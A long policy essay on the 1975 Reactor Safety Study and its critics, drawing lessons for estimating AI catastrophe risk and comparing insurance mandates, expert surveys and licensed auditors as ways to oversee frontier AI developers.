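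This comparison was misleading in two ways. Most of the everyday figures came from recorded deaths, while the reactor figure came from a calculation that nobody had been able to test. The reactor figure also left out people who would die of cancer years later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the study's results imply fewer than ten early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,100 if that rate lasted 30 years.

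The summary did give the cancer figures, but in a separate table. According to a footnote, the charts left out delayed deaths because there were no comparable data for other kinds of accident. This justified comparing only early deaths, but not labelling them simply "fatalities".

### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its summary, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included past critics and defenders of the study. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience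 had already shown.

The reviewers could not tell whether the study's estimate of a one in 20,000 yearly chance of a melt per reactor was too high or too low, but they were certain that its range of uncertainty was too narrow. For 100 reactors, the study's uncertainty factor of five gives a yearly chance of a melt between one in 1,000 and one in 40. If the true factor were 20, the range would be one in 4,000 to one in 10, and an official might well find the upper end unacceptable.

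The reviewers gave several reasons for widening the range. The team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Some data were very sparse, and the team had handled failures with a shared cause badly.

The study estimated, for example, the chance that three neighbouring rods used to shut down a reactor would all fail. Each rod had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing. If the rods failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a trillion. If a shared cause made all three fail in 1% of the cases when one did, the chance would be one in a million. The team took the square root of the product of these two figures, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The team had no good reason to prefer its method to an ordinary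 average, which would have given one in 2 million, about 500 times higher.

They also criticised the team's analysis of Browns Ferry, where four valves had failed after five and a half hours because they had used up their compressed air. The team treated the failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. By the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on its last tank of petrol would have about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

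The team had given operators too little credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry, which would make its estimate of the risk too high. It had also probably underestimated fires and earthquakes, which would make the estimate too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a response from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study had understated the risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and had probably overstated it. The institute had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the reviewers had not ruled it out. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

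Outsiders had commented on a draft in 1974, but the process did not work well. The final report was nearly a foot thick, and even specialists struggled to follow a calculation from one volume to another. Much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, where, the reviewers wrote, "there were surely some inhibitions". One company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 remained in the final version. Several people had asked the team to relabel "fatalities" as "early fatalities" in the summary's charts, but it did not.

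### The regulator withdraws its support

In 1975 the NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 a later chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the study's summary. The NRC also said it no longer considered the overall estimate of accident risk reliable.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but they could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities. This was sensible, because an error that affects two designs equally can make both probabilities wrong without changing which design appears safer. Anyone who requested a copy of the study would also get the Lewis report. But Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled that the public rebuke "had a chilling effect on the staff", according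 to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The Reactor Safety Study had described much of this. It found that most of the risk came from small leaks, routine equipment trouble and human error, not from the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators worried about most. It also discussed a relief valve failing to close and said that operators would have to act to prevent a meltdown.

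The NRC and the industry had nevertheless continued to concentrate on large pipe breaks, and the NRC had assumed that safety systems designed for a large leak could also handle a small one. The staff analysis in *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, concluded that the NRC had taken the study as confirmation of its own good work. The study's most useful findings therefore had little effect. Lewis and colleagues had complained about the same neglect six months before the accident.

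The accident is weaker evidence about the study's probabilities. The presidential commission's staff calculated that the study's best estimates implied a 13% chance of an accident by then, after about 400 reactor-years, and its upper estimates an 80% chance. These figures must include accidents less severe than the core melts in the study, because a risk of one in 20,000 per reactor-year gives only a 2% chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years. Even if Three Mile Island counts as a melt, it is only some evidence that the risk was higher than the study estimated, and one event can't show how much higher.

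### What reactor analysts had that AI analysts lack

Rasmussen's team could concentrate on the melting of reactor fuel, because a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. There is no equivalent event that must happen before an AI model can cause great harm. The team could also use data on thousands of past pump and valve failures, while SaferAI had no data on how an AI model's ability to solve a hacking puzzle affects real attacks. Criminals will also look for another way in when a defender blocks one, while a pump does not change its behaviour after an engineer fixes a valve.

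The reviewers considered a range of a factor of five too narrow, even with these advantages. An AI developer or forecaster who claims a narrower range for the risk of a catastrophe should have to explain why.

The AEC's interest seems to have affected the presentation more than the calculation. The commissioners approved the study expecting it to confirm that the chance of a melt was one in a million. The 1974 draft put it at one in 17,000, almost 60 times higher. A team adjusting its results to please its sponsor would hardly have published that figure. But the summary kept the comparisons Ramey wanted, and Lewis and colleagues described its tone as generally "soothing". An official reading a developer's risk report should therefore check whether the summary matches the detailed results, as well as whether the tests were sound.

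### How the method entered regulation

The Lewis review gave the NRC an independent reason to stop using the study's overall risk estimate while keeping the parts that worked, though it did not produce a better estimate.

Part of the study had already made a reactor safer. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the study had found a weakness in the valves separating the high-pressure cooling system from low-pressure pipes. A change in inspections cut the chance of an accident caused by those valves failing by a factor of 20. The change was worth making even if the original estimate of that chance was wrong by a factor of ten.

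The review's effect on the NRC's staff might have left the method little used, but the Three Mile Island accident gave them a strong reason to return to it. The NRC soon analysed the reliability of backup water supplies at every US commercial reactor. By 1982, its chairman considered probabilistic assessment important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

In April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft study of five plants that updated and extended the 1975 work. This time the study had a formal panel of outside reviewers, including Rasmussen and a British safety specialist. In the 1990s the owners of all US nuclear plants submitted probabilistic assessments of their own reactors, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia. Assessing each plant can reveal a shared power supply or a badly placed valve that an average for 100 reactors would not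 show.

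## Proposals to have insurers or licensed auditors judge the risk

American reactor owners also had to buy liability insurance, so insurers had to price the risk of an accident themselves. Some researchers want insurers to do the same for frontier AI. Others want governments to license private auditors to examine developers from the inside.

The case for relying on insurers is that they lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas an expert on a forecasting panel who is wrong by a factor of ten risks little more than embarrassment. An insurer that underestimates a risk charges too little to cover its claims, and one that overestimates it loses customers to cheaper rivals. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI adds that an insurer gains if the risk falls after it has sold a policy, so it has a reason to monitor customers and encourage precautions.

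### Trout's insurance mandate

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that a few frontier developers should have to insure themselves against named catastrophes. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business that would probably gain from such a law, though it did not fund the paper. Trout compares a weak mandate with a better one:

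| | Weak mandate | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | many developers and businesses that use AI | a few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | many kinds, mostly small and frequent | named catastrophes |
| Most the insurer pays (the limit) | about $100 million | about $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | insurers may add many | none for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms |
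| Insurance from a developer's own subsidiary | allowed | barred |

Large companies often own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout would bar developers from using one because the parent would still bear its own losses, and nobody outside the company would have judged the risk.

Ordinary insurers are unlikely to offer $2 billion of this cover, so Trout suggests two ways to create an insurer that would. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the state could force insurance companies to pool their money in a joint underwriting association, which would charge more.

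Either body would almost certainly be a monopoly, which weakens part of the case for insurers, because a seller that developers have to buy from doesn't lose customers by overestimating the risk. A mutual would at least return surplus money to its members, but those members are the developers, and they would all pay less each year if it chose a low estimate. The losses that those payments failed to cover might not occur for decades. Trout would require a high financial strength rating, which should limit underpricing if the rating agency can tell when the mutual's estimate is too low.

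A mutual would also give developers a reason to watch one another. If it had five equal members, for example, each would pay a fifth of the cost of a rival's disaster. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal to make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes. It notes that many of the largest US law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete for clients.

### From a premium to a probability

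Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few specialist firms would sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cover of $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects the normal market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

The premium has to cover running costs such as salaries and a return for the investors whose capital backs the policy, as well as expected claims, so it does not show that insurers see a 6% to 10% yearly chance of catastrophe. Insurers also add a charge for ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, explains this charge as a defence against the winner's curse. Suppose five insurers estimate a 4% risk at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. The one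 that estimated 2% offers the lowest price, wins the customer and loses money on average, so a sensible insurer adds a margin in case its own estimate is too low.

Here are two invented insurers that charge the same price for $300 million of cover:

| Part of the yearly premium | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $12 million | $6 million |
| Return on capital | $6 million | $6 million |
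| Running costs | $3 million | $3 million |
| Charge for ambiguity | $3 million | $9 million |
| Total | $24 million | $24 million |
| Estimated chance of a claim for the full limit | 4% | 2% |

An official who saw only the price could not tell which insurer thought the danger was greater. The implied probability also depends on the size of the claim. If a typical claim came to half the limit, insurer A's $12 million would imply an 8% chance of a claim. A mandate could solve much of this problem by requiring insurers to file their estimates of probability and severity separately from their prices.

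The limit creates a bigger gap, because an insurer that never pays more than $2 billion has no financial reason to find out whether a disaster would cost $3 billion or $3 trillion. Its premium would reflect the chance of a very bad event but hardly any of the tail risk that worries governments most. Trout expects efforts to prevent insurable disasters to help prevent worse ones too. That seems likely for theft of model weights, but less likely for a danger that appears only in much more capable systems.

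A high premium might not change a developer's behaviour either. If the premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. If an extra month of testing cut the premium by a quarter, the company would save $50 million, probably much less than it would lose by releasing a model a month late. If insurance were mandatory, an insurer could have more effect by refusing cover until the developer had done the tests, because the developer could not legally operate without cover.

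### What happened with cyber insurance

The best-known critics of this approach are Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they discuss the example of cyber insurance. US officials hoped in 2012 that cyber insurers would discover which precautions worked and reward customers who took them, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly did not happen. Insurers sent out long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers set prices by a customer's revenue and industry, so improving security did little to lower a company's premium.

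Insurers also lacked data, because victims hid attacks and attackers changed their methods. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that the lawyers whom insurers hired after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case people suing the customer obtained the record. This protected the customer in court but left insurers without evidence they needed to learn from.

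Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the total risk fairly well, even if they cannot tell a careful customer from a careless one. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. But Trout also says that insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and that anything below 40% suggests overpricing. The 2017 figure shows that insurers charged enough, but it is weak evidence that they knew how likely losses were. They also excluded many catastrophes from their policies. Trout blames the later losses largely on the pandemic, but part of the ransomware surge came in 2019, before the pandemic.

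Trout's second reply is more convincing. Even a crude premium that rises with a developer's size makes it somewhat more expensive to deploy AI widely, and insurers can refuse cover to a company that lacks basic protections.

If insurers can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, insurance may make developers less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $300 million loss from 4% to 2%. An uninsured developer should buy it, because it reduces losses by an average of $6 million a year. But a fully insured developer saves nothing unless the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium.

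AI also changes faster than most things insurers cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that the length of task an AI agent can complete is doubling about every four months, so records of past losses soon go out of date. Their co-authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They want insurers to set prices partly by testing a customer's AI systems. An insurer would then face SaferAI's problem of turning test scores into expected losses.

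Most of the people who could help the mutual assess risk work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers, as companies in the nuclear industry do. This would improve the mutual's technical knowledge, but those engineers would be assessing their own employers or direct rivals.

Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites reporting by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage by April 2026. A refusal gives officials no estimate of the risk. The insurer may consider AI very dangerous, or it may only be unable to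 work out a price.

If insurers left the market after a mandate took effect, developers might have to stop work regardless of the actual risk. Trout would prevent this by requiring insurers to join the pool. Private insurers have pulled back before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many excluded terrorism from their cover or raised prices enormously. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

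Trout claims more broadly that insurers handle dangers they have thought of much better than dangers they have not. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and fared reasonably well during COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. A mandate that names particular AI catastrophes would at least make someone model them.

### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main model for Trout's proposal. Utilities had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Act required operators to carry insurance, made clear who would be liable, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their resources in what became American Nuclear Insurers.

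Trout would similarly make AI developers liable for a catastrophe without proof of fault, protect everyone else from being sued for it, and cap the total liability. The cap would keep premiums affordable, but victims of the largest disasters would depend on the government for compensation, as they would without a cap if the developer went bankrupt.

The nuclear pool's engineers inspect each plant and add a surcharge if they find problems, a kind of scrutiny that cyber insurers mostly failed to apply. These surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings and the industry's own safety index, so they appear to reflect real differences in safety. Plant owners also have a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. The institute's warnings once led to the dismissal of a utility's chief executive and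 chief operating officer.

But reactors are easier to inspect than AI models, because a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while developers release new models every few months. The government also inspects reactors, so it is hard to know how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957, which suggests that decades of experience have not made insurers willing to bear a much larger loss.

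Trout's most striking evidence is a 1981 study that used insurance premiums to infer the accident rate insurers were assuming. The study put it at one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, 50 times the rate in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. A 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, when the industry's record was one serious accident in roughly 400 reactor-years, so the insurers may have taken their figure from that record instead of predicting it. Premiums also cover running costs and a charge for ambiguity, and if the study did not subtract these, the insurers' true estimate was lower than one in 400.

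For its share of the scheme's cover, the government charged each plant a fee based only on maximum power output. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2024, Trout proposed that the government insure against AI disasters too large for any private insurer, and avoid such crude fees by charging developers according to a survey of experts. Because officials could not easily reward experts for being right about a disaster that may never happen, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn money for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

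The rule works because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen something alarming expects other experts to have seen it too, and expects those who have not seen it to underestimate how many are alarmed.

Suppose a survey asks 100 experts whether the yearly chance of a certain disaster is above 1%. They all start out thinking that a high and a low danger are equally likely. If the danger is high, 60 of them will see worrying evidence, and if it is low, 20 will. An expert who has seen such evidence should put the chance that the danger is high at 75% and predict that 50% of experts will answer yes. An expert who has not should put that chance at 33% and predict that 33% will answer yes.

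The score for an answer is

ln(share of experts who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If the danger is high and everyone is honest, 60% say yes and the average prediction is 42.5%, so "yes" scores ln(0.6/0.425), or 0.34. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Answer | Score if the danger is high | Score if it is low | Average for an expert with worrying evidence | Average for an expert without it |
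|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do best on average by telling the truth. The full rule also pays for accurate predictions, so experts have no reason to distort them.

This result holds only if the experts share similar starting beliefs, expect most of the others to be honest, and have no larger stake in the answer. The rule also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if the whole profession has misjudged AI, its honest answers will be wrong.

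A developer has a larger stake, because low estimates reduce its fee. Trout suggests either paying far more for good answers or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee. But under the second option, a developer's answer would affect only its competitors' fees, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Collusion could defeat the rule. Suppose the danger is high, but half of the 60 worried experts secretly agree to answer no, so only 30% say yes. If the predictions stay the same, "yes" scores −0.35 and "no" scores 0.22, so the liars score higher than the experts who told the truth.

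Trout would fine colluders heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most participants were independent of developers. That independence may be hard to achieve because so many experts have ties to the industry. Trout would also forbid participants to survey other experts shortly beforehand, since they could then copy the results into their predictions. Participants could also copy from public panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, but suppressing those panels would deprive governments of useful information. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

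### Licensed verifiers and auditors

Other proposals rely on professional examiners. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has suggested "regulatory markets", in which AI developers have to pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses. The nonprofit Fathom has turned a similar idea from the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation, whose supporters call the examiners independent verification organisations.

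The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would bring licensed verifiers into federal law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted material at any time. This requirement would apply to companies that have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

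The Secretary could then restrict the model, but a first order would expire after 45 days and a longer one would need a written finding. The developer could also demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. If the government had relied on an imminent catastrophic risk in June instead of export law, the bill would have given Anthropic several protections it lacked.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this test requires estimating both, but the summary includes no probability or method. Verifiers might well just rate precautions as "adequate", much as developers now rate risk as "low".

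An audit of compliance is even less ambitious, because it checks only whether a company did what it promised. An auditor could approve a company that carefully followed a weak policy. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom article in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to "an independent crash test" of the product. The comparison is somewhat generous, because engineers understand how cars crash better than experts understand how AI might cause harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that experts still struggle to build AI tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

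Auditors would also need much better access than they usually get. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers normally set the terms in private contracts and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public. The researchers want auditors to see the inside of models, training records and minutes of safety decisions, and to interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second relies less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and the researchers say the top two are not yet feasible. Several of them, including Trout, work for organisations that test models or insure AI, so they have a professional interest in more auditing as well as experience of its limits.

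### Who pays the referee

The main objection to verifiers is that developers would choose and pay them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this would give verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It argues that mandatory insurance would be better because insurers would risk their own capital.

Fathom replies that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a bad verifier's licence. But verifiers would also compete for customers, and a developer could prefer the least demanding one. The threat of losing a licence is weak when disasters are rare. For example, a lenient verifier worth $500 million might keep a contract that brings in $10 million a year in profit, and face a 1% yearly chance that a disaster exposes its leniency and destroys the firm. The expected cost of leniency would be $5 million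 a year, so a verifier that cared only about money would be lenient.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example of what an auditor stands to lose. Andersen collapsed because it had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, but the risk of collapse had not stopped it from approving them.

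An insurer that underprices a rare disaster can also make money for years before it has to pay. The advantage of insurance is that the insurer owes money under its contract once a disaster happens, whereas a verifier loses its licence only if someone shows that it did poor work.

| | Licensed verifier | Developers' mutual | Forced insurance pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | the developer | developers together | the government |
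| Who pays it | the developer | developers | developers |
| What it produces | a judgement on precautions | a price | a price |
| Who loses if it is too lenient | the verifier, if someone proves it | developers | insurance companies |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before taking jobs at the companies they audit. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. The simplest model would probably have developers pay into a fund and the licensing office assign the verifier. Developers would still pay for the work, but they couldn't dismiss a verifier for being strict. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's audit office would instead report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, which would reveal a lack of independence but not prevent it.

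An insurer needs someone to inspect the developer and could hire an auditor to do it. The auditor would then have less reason to please the developer. This works best if the developer does not own the insurer.

### Which of these ideas are in use

Trout's mandate is still a proposal, but companies already sell some AI insurance. Google has arranged for Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer it through Google Cloud, though Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such deals as exceptions. Trout's reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists start-ups in the field, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Trout and colleagues think that cover in the billions is possible by 2030, but that the most extreme risks may still need a mutual insurer owned by developers and government support.

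On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Auditors will check each year whether leading developers have followed their own safety frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after heavy industry influence. Neither New York's law nor California's requires such audits (Cooley, 2026).

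Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia is studying a licensing system. Sources disagree on whether California's SB 813 passed. The Institute for Law & AI says that the bill, which would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, failed in 2026. The Transparency Coalition wrote on 28 October that legislators had enacted it as a measure to set up working groups on standards, along with a public register of AI auditors. Both could be right if legislators removed the protection from lawsuits before passing the bill.

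The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers, so passing it could end the Illinois requirement.
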